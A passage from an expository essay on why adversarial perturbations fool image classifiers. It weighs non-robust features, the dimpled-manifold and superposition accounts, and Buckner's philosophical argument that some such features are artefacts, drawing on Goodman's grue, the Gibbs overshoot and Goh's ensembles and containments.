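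Li and colleagues trained networks on each set of filtered pictures in four ways. Besides supervised learning, which uses labels, they used three methods that do not: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal numbers and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues, using only supervised learning, had found the two kinds of filtered pictures about equally useful.

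Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training, but the low ratio is weak evidence that the patterns are unreal. The filter starts from a picture unrelated to the label and barely changes how it looks. A method that never sees the labels will therefore learn mostly about the visible objects, and could do badly even if a faint pattern predicted the label perfectly.

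Their transfer experiment provides stronger evidence. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. What an attack exploits therefore depends heavily on training, even when the photographs are the same. This is evidence against the view that the data alone determine the vulnerability, but weaker evidence against the explanation based on shared features, since networks with different training goals may learn different features from the same photographs.

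Li and colleagues also found that robust features did not guarantee a robust network. They trained networks in the four ways on the pictures filtered through a robust network, then attacked the resulting networks with a stronger method at a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 0.23%. They infer that part of the vulnerability comes from the models.

### A boundary that clings to the photographs

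*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric explanation. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural pictures occupy only a thin surface (a manifold) in the space of all images, like a sheet of paper floating in a room. A classifier divides the whole room with a boundary, but it is trained only on points near the sheet.

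Shamir and colleagues propose that during training, the boundary first moves close to the sheet almost everywhere, and then develops shallow dimples that put each training picture on the correct side. Real guacamole is far from a cat along the sheet, but the region that the network labels "guacamole" begins just below the sheet. An attack moves the picture this short distance off the sheet, which would explain why the perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole.

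The model could also explain the relabelling result. Suppose all ordinary photographs lie at height 0, and the network classifies images above its boundary as "cat" and those below it as "guacamole".

1. The first network's boundary passes at −1 beneath the cats and at +1 above the guacamoles.
2. The attack moves the cats down to −2, where they get the label "guacamole", and moves the guacamoles up to +2, where they get the label "cat".
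3. A new network trains on these pictures. Its boundary passes one unit above the pictures at −2 and one unit below those at +2.
4. The new boundary is therefore at −1 where the cats are and at +1 where the guacamoles are, just like the first one. The new network labels the original photographs correctly.

The third step depends on the boundary staying close to the training pictures. A flat boundary at height 0 would separate the new training set equally well, but it would pass through the ordinary photographs and classify none of them reliably.

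There is some evidence that the boundary clings to the surface on which the pictures lie. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling. They also approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and split perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger and had nearly all the effect. The part along the surface made changes that a person could make sense of, such as beginning to open the loops of an "8" to turn it into a "2".

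An autoencoder discards fine detail, however, so a faint pattern found in real photographs could count as perpendicular to its approximate surface. The experiment therefore does not show that the perturbation's pattern is absent from real photographs. Shamir and colleagues associate the perpendicular directions with non-robust features and call the two explanations complementary. They leave open why adversarial examples transfer.

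### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A network can store a feature as a direction in this space. The stronger the feature, the further the point lies in that direction. A later layer reads the feature by multiplying each number in the list by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results.

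Two features can be at right angles in two dimensions, so changing one doesn't change the reading of the other. A third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. If two features have directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, one with strength 1 adds 0.5 to the reading of the other. This false reading is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

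Superposition lets a network store much more than it otherwise could. It does little harm on ordinary pictures because most features are absent from most pictures, so few false readings occur at once. The network can also apply a threshold that sets small readings to zero. But an attacker can choose many small changes whose false readings add up in the same direction.

Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature j has a direction vⱼ of length 1, the directions are spread evenly, and there are no thresholds. The attacker may change the features' strengths by amounts δ₁ to δ₁₀₀, whose combined size (the square root of their summed squares) is at most ε.

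1. Without overlap, the attacker's best option is to spend the whole change on feature j, which moves its reading by ε.
2. With overlap, changing another feature i by δᵢ moves the reading of j by δᵢ × (vⱼ·vᵢ), where vⱼ·vᵢ measures the overlap between the two directions.
3. The worst change makes each δᵢ proportional to the overlap. It moves the reading by ε × √(Σᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)²), where the sum runs over all 100 features, including j itself.
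4. The squared lengths of the 100 directions add up to 100. An even spread divides this equally among the 20 dimensions, so the sum in step 3 is 100/20 = 5 and the reading moves by √5 × ε, or about 2.2ε.

Feature j contributes 1 to the sum of squared overlaps, which is 5, and the other 99 features contribute 4, so a typical overlap is only about 0.2. Yet four fifths of the movement comes from changes to these other features. A random change of the same total size would typically move the reading by only 0.22ε.

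The attacker gains even more if the limit applies to each feature separately. If every feature's strength may change by ε, the reading can move by as much as 21ε, because 99 overlaps of about 0.2 can all add to the feature's own change. Thresholds would block some of this movement, but they are set for the interference in ordinary pictures, and an attack can exceed them.

### Changing superposition and robustness in a small network

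The arithmetic shows that interference could make a network vulnerable, and experiments with small networks test whether it does. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the AI company Goodfire use a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. They measure its vulnerability by how much a small attack increases the reconstruction error.

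Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the training data. When features are rare, interference does less harm, so the network stores more of them. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. The networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack designed for this kind of network. Vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap.

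Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which could itself affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would tend to make networks with more superposition look more robust, so it cannot explain the trend. They then held feature frequency fixed and trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the two networks they compared in detail, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

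Gorton and Lewis had less control in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows its full list of features, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders described robust versions of the network more accurately than ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the robust versions have less superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better descriptions.

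Pictures attacked in many small steps also activated more of the autoencoder's features, an average of 351 in the last layer compared with 126 for ordinary pictures. A one-step attack barely raised the number, to 128. One would expect the larger rise if the attack activated many unrelated features at once. But an autoencoder that had learned to describe ordinary activity might also need more features to describe unusual activity, whatever caused it.

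Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in the real classifier. They could only make the network more robust and look for signs that superposition had changed. They therefore cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition, or rule out other causes.

### Why networks with similar overlaps share adversarial examples

Networks that start from different random weights could store the same features in different arrangements, so an attack tailored to one arrangement might fail on another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead the networks to similar arrangements.

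They designed a task in which every input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The correct label of an attacked input is therefore a matter of arithmetic, and nobody has to assume that it stayed the same. The network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions. To move its answer from class s to class t, the best perturbation is proportional to

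Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the table of weights that compresses the input, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. The perturbation changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ, including classes that seem irrelevant. Standard attacks, which know nothing of this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. Their average cosine similarity with the formula's answer was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

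When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a separate direction, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The only way to change its answer was to change which class really had the most evidence. The next table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct under attack as Stevinson and colleagues added classes.

| | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
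|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

To test whether attacks transfer between networks, networks with seven classes and two dimensions were trained on three kinds of data. If evidence for two classes often appears together, overlap between their directions causes frequent errors, so training tends to arrange the directions to interfere less. With no correlations, many arrangements work equally well. Networks with different random starts learned different ones, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

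The networks do not need to use identical numbers for this to happen. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best perturbation stays the same when all the directions are rotated together, which leaves the angles between them unchanged.

They looked for the same effect in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, by inserting a narrow layer just before the final scores. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between these classes. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten.

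Shi and colleagues point out that these networks' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. The networks were therefore still vulnerable when interference in the final layer had come to predict the attacks poorly. Interference in earlier layers might explain this, but the experiment measured it only in the final layer.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. In their toy task it creates adversarial examples, and these disappear when the classes no longer overlap. But a network without superposition can be vulnerable for other reasons. The ideal classifier for the two invented measurements A and B has only two features and doesn't need to store them in overlapping directions, yet a small change to B still reverses its answer. The network trained on Nakkiran's black and white pictures is another example, because memorised errors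 are enough to make it vulnerable.

### Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition

If interference were the main cause of vulnerability, making a network robust should generally reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly the activity is spread over the features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

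F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2.

Adversarial training raised F by up to a factor of two in small networks that distinguished only two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones tended to lose them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

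This contradicts the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. Interference could still be a cause of vulnerability, because a robust network could store more features in a safer arrangement, such as the opposed pairs in the toy experiments. The measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. Shi and colleagues reviewed both sets of experiments in September 2026 and concluded that it is still unclear how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary deep networks.

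### How interference could produce the relabelling result

Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they give this explanation in a single sentence.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions. The direction for "dog" is (1, 0), "wheel" is (0.5, 0.87) and "brick" is (0.5, −0.87). If an attacker adds 0.1 of "wheel" and 0.1 of "brick" to a picture of a cat, the network's internal state moves by (0.1, 0), exactly as it would if the attacker had added 0.1 of "dog". The network's dog feature therefore becomes slightly active, although the attacker added only traces of wheels and bricks.

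A second network then trains on many such pictures labelled "dog". If it has arranged these features in the same way as the first, it learns to label (1, 0) as "dog". A real photograph of a dog, with visible ears and fur, also moves the network's internal state in that direction, so the network answers correctly. It has learned to recognise dogs even though the perturbations contained no hidden dog pattern.

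Interference can explain the relabelling result only if features overlap in similar ways in the two networks. If the second network instead had "brick" at (−0.5, 0.87), the same perturbation would move its state by (0, 0.17), at right angles to "dog", and training would attach the label to a direction that real dogs do not activate. The relabelling experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the similarity would have to come mainly from the data. Stevinson and colleagues showed that strong correlations can produce similar overlaps in toy networks, but those networks all had the same design and were trained on correct labels.

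Engstrom and colleagues consider a related possibility, in which a feature combines a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one, and an attack changes only the useless part. They argue that a network trained on the attacked images would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on real photographs, but the networks in their experiment did fairly well. This argument assumes that the new network can separate the two parts, which it cannot do if "dog" and "wheel plus brick" produce the same internal state.

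The example also complicates what counts as a feature. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, the network's "dog" output is a useful non-robust feature, because it is high for real dogs but faint wheels and bricks can also raise it. Yet the perturbation doesn't match any faint pattern in dog photographs. This is a version of Nakkiran's objection. An experiment can therefore confirm that useful non-robust features exist without showing that the part perturbations exploit is a pattern in the photographs.

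### What would tell the two explanations apart

The disagreement is about whether the added pattern occurs more often in real photographs of the target class than in photographs of other classes. A linear classifier could help test this, because it has no narrow hidden layer that forces features to overlap. Researchers could train it on fixed-target pictures made to fool a deep network, then test it on ordinary photographs. If it labelled them correctly more often than chance, the perturbations would have to contain pixel patterns that real members of the class share. Failure would be less informative, because a linear classifier would miss complicated patterns.

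The relabelling experiment could also be run on the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, where the features and the correct answers are known. If interference explains the result, a second network should learn from the mislabelled inputs when correlations force both networks to arrange the features in the same way, and learn little when the arrangements differ. Nakkiran's result fits this prediction but does not confirm that interference is the cause, because perturbations that contain no shared features would also fail to transfer, and a second network would learn little from them.

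If researchers could be sure that widening a network stopped its features from overlapping, they could distinguish the two explanations more directly. Vulnerability caused by interference between features should then disappear, while vulnerability caused by faint but predictive patterns should remain. This test is not yet possible in large networks, because nobody can list all the features or keep them from overlapping.

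Both explanations could also be true of the same network. An attack follows the gradient, which combines everything that would change the network's output, so one perturbation may contain a real trace of the target class, interference from unrelated features and an accident of training.

The faint patterns in the data may also contribute to the crowding. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels. This suggests that robust training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. However, the design made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times larger, so losing a weak one barely affected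 the network's performance, and because Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers with different random starts developed similar overlaps between classes, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. These overlaps reflect real similarities between the photographs, so an attack that exploits them can depend on facts about cats and dogs even if the pattern it adds is no more common in photographs of dogs than in any others.

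## Artefacts as a third category between signal and noise

The patterns that attacks exploit may therefore come partly from the photographs and partly from the network. Buckner argues that the debate has neglected this possibility. Some non-robust features may be artefacts, although critics have called them clumps of random noise and defenders have called them real patterns in the data. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. It reappears under the same conditions, so people can use it, unlike noise, to make correct predictions. But anyone who mistakes it for a property of the thing observed will draw wrong conclusions.

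### Horns, lenses and a forest

Buckner's simplest example of an artefact is the Doppler effect. If a train passes at 30 metres per second while sounding a 400-hertz horn, a person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as it approaches and 368 as it leaves, because the sound waves bunch up in front of the train and spread out behind it. A listener unfamiliar with the effect might conclude that the horn had changed its note, but one who understands it can calculate the train's speed from the two frequencies. Weather forecasters measure the speed of storms in much the same way.

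*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, also gives the example of lens flares, the streaks and discs that bright light leaves in a photograph. They are good evidence of the light's position and strength, but their appearance depends as much on the diameter and filtering of the lens as on the light. They seldom fool anyone, because people know what causes them.

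Another example is Buckner's own migraine auras, which are jagged, shimmering arcs that spread across the field of vision over half an hour or more. While working in Germany, Buckner had auras only when cycling through one particular forest, probably because sunlight was flickering through the trees. An aura was therefore a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, it would count as a highly useful feature for working out where Buckner was. But the aura came from the effect of flickering light on the visual cortex and was not part of the forest.

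In the relabelling experiments, artefacts could help the new network predict labels if it processes pictures much as the first network does. Such artefacts could arise, for example, from overlap between features in superposition.

### The Gibbs overshoot

Buckner's closest parallel to machine learning comes from signal processing. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves, which are easy to calculate with, but it copes badly with sudden jumps. Take a signal that equals −1 when x is between −π and 0, and +1 when x is between 0 and π. Its approximation with N waves is

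S(x) = (4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … + (sin (2N−1)x)/(2N−1)].

Just after the jump, this sum rises above +1 before settling near that value. Its slope is proportional to sin(2Nx)/sin x, which first reaches zero at x = π/(2N), so the first and highest peak is there.

| Number of waves | Distance from the jump to the peak | Height of the peak (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 | 1.273 |
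| 5 | 0.314 | 1.182 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 1.179 |
| 125 | 0.013 | 1.179 |

After the first few waves, adding more moves the peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. As N grows, the height approaches (2/π) × ∫₀^π (sin t)/t dt, or about 1.179. No finite number of waves removes the peak, but at any fixed point the approximation eventually settles on the true value, because the peak moves past that point towards the jump.

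The signal never rises above 1, so the peak is not part of it. The peak isn't random either, since the same jump and the same number of waves, N, always produce the same peak. Anyone who knows N can use the peak to find the jump, which is exactly π/(2N) to its left, but will get a value 18% too high if they read the signal's strength at the peak.

### Green, grue and the patterns people notice

Philosophers have long asked whether to rely on a pattern that has predicted well so far. Nelson Goodman gave the question a new form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

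Let t be the start of 2040. Every emerald examined so far is green and, by the definition, also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. The first claim implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Neither claim requires any emerald to change colour. Everyone expects the emeralds to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies this expectation.

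Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a date and combines two simpler colours. He invented a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with both words, "green" would be the contrived word, since it would mean "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things and justify predictions, and for all anyone knows, that entrenchment could be an accident of history.

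The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that evolution helped shape people's sense of similarity, which leads them, for example, to group green things together. His essay "Natural Kinds", in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), describes this sense as "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". Animals that grouped things badly would have expected the wrong foods and dangers. Quine wrote, in a line recorded on the quotation site Quotewise, that creatures whose expectations always turn out false show a "praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

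This explains why people find green more natural than grue, but it works less well as a justification. If t is still in the future, animals that grouped things by grue would have survived just as well as those that grouped them by green. To conclude that green will remain the better guide, one has to assume that what worked in the past will keep working, which is the kind of inference Goodman wanted to justify.

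Quine also did not think science should keep to the similarities people are born to notice. The same essay describes science moving away from the "animal sense of similarity" towards one that scientific theory determines. A whale looks like a fish, for example, but biologists group it with cows because of its ancestry and anatomy.

Buckner argues that non-robust features reopen the question. An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer without changing a person's, so it involves patterns that don't affect people's sense of similarity. Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust the patterns that strike them as natural, but no reason to think that other patterns are unreliable. Human perception evolved for finding food and avoiding predators, and there is little reason to expect it to be equally good at tasks such as predicting how proteins fold.

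The comparison with grue is loose. Everyone understands what "grue" means, but no evidence from before 2040 can count against it. People can easily test non-robust features on new photographs, even though they cannot recognise them, and the features have passed many such tests. The comparison fits better when conditions change. The networks that Mouton and colleagues trained on clean medical scans did well until the scans were blurred or noisy, much as predictions based on grue would do well until 2040.

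Buckner also treats "non-robust" as though it meant incomprehensible to people. Ilyas and colleagues define it by whether a small change to the input can reverse the feature, so evidence that a feature is non-robust is not evidence that people cannot understand it. A pattern could be too complicated for anyone to recognise and still withstand every small change.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

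Many animals, and some people, have four kinds of colour receptor instead of the three most people have. Suppose two feathers produce the same response in all three human receptors, but one produces a response of 0.1 in a bird's fourth receptor and the other a response of 0.8. The feathers look identical and dull to a person, but a bird sees a strong contrast between them. Buckner notes that a mating display can depend on such a contrast, so a biologist who dismissed it because people cannot see it would fail to understand the display.

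A network might likewise detect real regularities in the data that humans cannot perceive. Buckner thinks this plausible because networks do so well at the board game Go and in particle physics, where the relevant patterns are complex and spread out. But the feather example is convincing largely because scientists can confirm the difference without relying on the birds' perception. An instrument that measures reflected light can show that the feathers differ, and biologists can also study how birds respond to them. Most non-robust features can currently be detected only with another neural network.

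The example also makes it harder to separate real patterns from artefacts. The light comes from the feather, but how its colour looks depends on the observer's receptors. Buckner recalls the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold because they unconsciously assumed different lighting. If depending on an observer made something an artefact, every colour would be an artefact.

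### When the same pattern is useful for one purpose and harmful for another

Engineers often define artefacts as unwanted patterns introduced by their methods, so whether a pattern is an artefact depends on what someone is trying to do. Buckner imagines a Fourier series of the electrical signal from a heart. The Gibbs overshoot may help someone measure the heart's rhythm by making the sharp transitions easier to pick out, but someone calibrating a pacemaker from the signal's voltage could make serious mistakes by taking the reading at the overshoot.

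Another case is the 2009 film *Star Trek*, in which one fan counted 721 lens flares. The director, J. J. Abrams, wanted them there to suggest a dazzlingly bright future, and Buckner concludes that they are not artefacts. This seems to confuse where the flares came from with whether to remove them. They arose in the lens, as they would in a holiday photograph, whether or not Abrams liked them. Whether to remove them depends on the purpose of the image. If "artefact" refers to origin alone, researchers can agree that a network's processing produces a feature and still disagree about whether to use it.

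With adversarial examples, too, knowing where a feature comes from does not settle what to do about it. A feature that arises from a network's processing might be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs but dangerous in one that reads X-rays. Knowing its origin does help predict when it will mislead.

### Goh's ensembles and containments

To decide which features to trust, Buckner wants a classification of them, and takes the first two categories from Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Goh considers only linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values:

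f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here a is the list of weights, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data, so dividing by it gives f a variance of 1. If an attacker may change the picture by a total distance of up to ε, the usefulness of f under the worst attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε × ‖a‖ / ‖a‖_Σ.

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is its fragility. A feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much it varies between ordinary pictures, because a small change to the pixels can then change its value a lot. For measurement B in the earlier invented example, the second term is twice the first, so an attack changes its usefulness from 0.89 to −0.89.

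Goh looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. He measured the usefulness and fragility of each of the main directions in which the pictures vary. The fine-grained directions were fragile but less useful, so no single direction was the kind of feature he was looking for. He found two ways to build such features by combining directions.

An ensemble adds up many fragile features that are almost useless by themselves:

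f(x) ∝ Σᵢ sign(E[y · aᵢᵀx]) × aᵢᵀx.

The sign makes every feature point towards the correct class on average. If the features are uncorrelated enough, their errors partly cancel and the weak evidence adds up.

A containment mixes one useful, robust feature with one useless, fragile feature:

a = α × a_robust + (1 − α) × a_fragile,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture remains useful because of the robust part, but an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part.

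The following invented example uses an attack limit of 0.2. The ensemble combines 100 features that vary independently within each class. The containment is 80% robust feature and 20% fragile feature.

| | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| Ensemble of 100 weak features | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Robust feature alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Containment | 0.78 | −0.21 |

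Buckner would keep ensembles in a mature science and distrust containments. No single member could replace an ensemble, because its usefulness comes from the combination. In the earlier version of the argument, Buckner suggests that people might call such a pattern a texture if they could recognise it. Removing the fragile part of the containment leaves a better feature, which is slightly more useful (0.80 rather than 0.78) and much harder to attack. Buckner compares the containment to grue, which also joins things that have no reason to belong together.

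This is a good reason to prefer the robust feature to the containment, but it doesn't show that containments are artefacts or that ensembles aren't. Goh's categories cover how a feature is put together but not where its parts come from. If most of the truck photographs came from one make of camera, an ensemble of faint traces left by the camera would predict "truck" very well but would still be an artefact of the camera. Buckner also describes an ensemble as robust, whereas Goh built it as an example of a useful feature that isn't robust. A science that kept ensembles would therefore have to protect them from small disturbances.

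Goh adds that nobody has a definition of a robust feature that separates the two constructions, although he accepts that the fixed-target relabelling experiment does distinguish them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that sorting features may be even harder. In its experiments, a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful. The paper argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, some features that look alien may be fragile versions of familiar ones, and putting them in separate categories would obscure the connection.

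### Tracing a feature to its origin

Researchers have traced one artefact of neural networks to its cause. Early networks for generating pictures often left a faint checkerboard pattern on them. These networks enlarged a small picture by placing overlapping patches on a bigger one. If each patch is three pixels wide and the next begins two pixels further along, two patches cover every second pixel and only one covers each pixel in between. In two dimensions, this unevenness can produce a checkerboard. Knowing the cause, researchers could predict the pattern from the patch width and the step between patches, and reduce it by enlarging the picture in another way.

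Buckner proposes doing the same for non-robust features. Researchers would vary the number of layers, the functions inside them, the training method and the data, and record which kinds of feature appear each time. Li and colleagues came close by comparing networks of the same design that had trained differently. But they measured which attacks transferred, which is easier than identifying the features behind them. The checkerboard was also easier to trace because anyone could see when it disappeared.

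### Agreement between differently built models

Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they use triangulation: they study the same question with several methods and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. For networks, this means training many different models on the same data and checking whether the same feature appears in all of them. Such a test would flag the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network.

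The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses similar reasoning about transfer, arguing that different hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bug. That is true of programs written independently, but programs that use the same faulty library will share its bugs, just as two cameras with the same lens will produce the same flare.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence of a real pattern when the models are more independent. Suppose a real pattern would appear in 90% of models and a particular artefact in 30%. If five models acquire their artefacts independently, finding a feature in all five multiplies the odds that it is a real pattern rather than an artefact by 3⁵ = 243. If the artefact comes from something all five models share, either all of them have it or none do, so the chance that all five have it is 30%. The chance for a real pattern is 0.9⁵ = 59%, so the odds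 increase by a factor of only about two.

Most image classifiers learn from the same few collections of photographs and use many of the same components. Different starting weights may make them only slightly more independent. In the toy experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, networks with different starting weights developed almost the same overlaps when the data were strongly correlated, so an agreement test would have wrongly classed the effects of those overlaps as real patterns.

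Training different models on the same data, as Buckner suggests, also cannot detect artefacts in the data themselves. If a camera or a compression method leaves a trace in every photograph of one class, any competent model may learn it. Detecting such a trace requires photographs from other sources, ideally of the same objects. The pictures in CIFAR-10.1, which Ilyas and colleagues used as a second test, come from a separate collection but may share cameras and file formats with the original set.

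Triangulation can also count against a real pattern, if one design of network detects it and the others miss it. Similarly, a panel of nine people and one bird would vote overwhelmingly that two feathers are the same colour, even if the bird could see a difference. Buckner acknowledges that to use triangulation, researchers need to know something about which design choices produce which features before they can tell what to vary.

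### Intervening on the feature

The earlier version of Buckner's argument proposes another test, which the journal version leaves out. If a feature is real, changing it should change something else in the world. The idea goes back to Plato's *Sophist*, which philosophers often paraphrase as saying that to be is to have causal power. Taking a drug that prevents migraine auras would do nothing to the forest, so the aura fails the test. Buckner suggests that a pattern a network finds in protein folding would be more credible if scientists could use it to produce the folds they wanted.

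Taken strictly, this test would reject many real patterns. Measles spots are real and good evidence of the disease, but painting over them doesn't cure it. The features in a photograph are usually effects too. Adding a gibbon pattern to a picture of a panda doesn't change any animal, whether the pattern is faint or a clearly visible face. Buckner accepts that requiring causal power may be too strict, and that some sciences may have to settle for patterns that hold up across many situations.

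Intervening on the possible causes of the feature would be more informative. Researchers could photograph the same dogs with several cameras and save the pictures in several formats. A faint pattern that stayed with the dogs would be evidence of a real feature of the dogs, while one that came and went with the camera would be an artefact of the camera. To test for artefacts of the network, researchers could keep the pictures the same and change one part of the network's design at a time. If the feature disappeared, they would need a second check, because the new design might have removed an artefact or lost the ability to detect something real.

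### Whether a theory of artefacts would have to solve Goodman's problem

*The strangest error*, a post on a site of the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), argues that Buckner's theory is impossible.

1. A theory of artefacts should predict which artefacts a system will have without anyone having to run the system.
2. The artefacts are whatever the trained model happens to have latched on to, and there is no reason to expect another method to pick out exactly the same ones.
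3. Even a theory that predicted them approximately would amount to a justified general principle of induction.
4. Goodman's problem shows that no such principle is available, since the only reasons to prefer green to grue are pragmatic.

The post treats strange errors (mistakes people would find radically wrong) as a kind of artefact, and concludes that nobody can have a theory of them either.

The first step requires more than Buckner asks for, which is a classification of features and an account of the conditions that produce each type. Researchers could build both by running many systems and comparing the results. The checkerboard pattern is a counterexample to the third step. Researchers can use its explanation to predict a class of artefacts from two design choices, before anyone trains the network, without needing a general principle for deciding which patterns to project into the future.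 Opticians can likewise predict lens flares although nobody has solved Goodman's problem. These explanations rely on induction, but so does every other scientific theory, including optics, and that does not make a theory impossible.

Goodman's view leaves room for theories of this limited kind. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) interprets Goodman as claiming only that "we cannot proceed in a general way", beyond saying that some kinds are relevant for this or that purpose. A theory that predicts when a network for reading X-rays will respond to traces of the scanner has a definite purpose and needs no general account of which patterns are natural. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, takes a similarly practical view. It separates the philosophical problems that AI must solve from those it must evade, and lists Quine's problem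 of natural kinds as one to evade.

HLRS makes a stronger point when it predicts that whenever engineers eliminate one strange error, another will develop. A catalogue of known artefacts cannot rule out an unknown one, and a new network design may introduce artefacts that no earlier design had. The Gibbs overshoot is easy to predict because the formula for the waves is short and explicit, whereas training produces millions of weights that nobody chose individually. Researchers may therefore explain many artefacts and still be unable to show that an unfamiliar feature is not another one.

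## Whether people perceive what the network responds to

Buckner's comparison with birds and feathers assumes that people cannot perceive the patterns that networks respond to. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this assumption on several thousand people. Their results seem to conflict, partly because a network's response can be intelligible to people in three ways:

- People can predict it, meaning that they can guess which wrong label the network gave.
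- People are swayed by the perturbation too, so that their own judgments move in the same direction as the network's.
- People can see a reason for it, such as the red stitching on the "baseball".

Someone who has learned that a certain speckle makes a network label an image "toaster" can predict the label without seeing any reason for it. A perturbation could also influence how people judge a picture even if they notice nothing unusual about it.

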